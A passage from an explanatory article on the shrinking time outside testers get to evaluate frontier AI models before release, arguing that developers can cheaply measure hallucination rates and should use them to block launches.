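Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. All the evaluations in the table after GPT-4o's were shorter. Apollo Research, another testing organization, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken much more time. But the table includes only evaluations whose length the developer or tester published, and GPT-5's lasted three weeks, so evaluation times have not fallen steadily.

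In July 2026, some testers still complained to Axios that they now got days instead of weeks for testing (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers also often had to share a connection with strict usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

These outside tests mostly look for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, so they provide little evidence of how carefully developers check facts. Measuring an error rate is quick. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3% and 4% at the usual level of statistical significance, a developer needs about 5,300 answers from each model. If each answer takes a minute and the system generates 100 at a time, each model's answers take less than an hour to generate, plus time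 for grading. Finding faults that nobody has thought to measure takes much longer, and fixing them can too.

A developer has little excuse for releasing a model without knowing whether it makes more errors than its predecessor. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised that hallucination could block future launches, even when users like the new model, but it didn't say what error rate would be too high. An obvious limit is the error rate of the model being replaced, with a separate and much stricter limit on dangerous answers.
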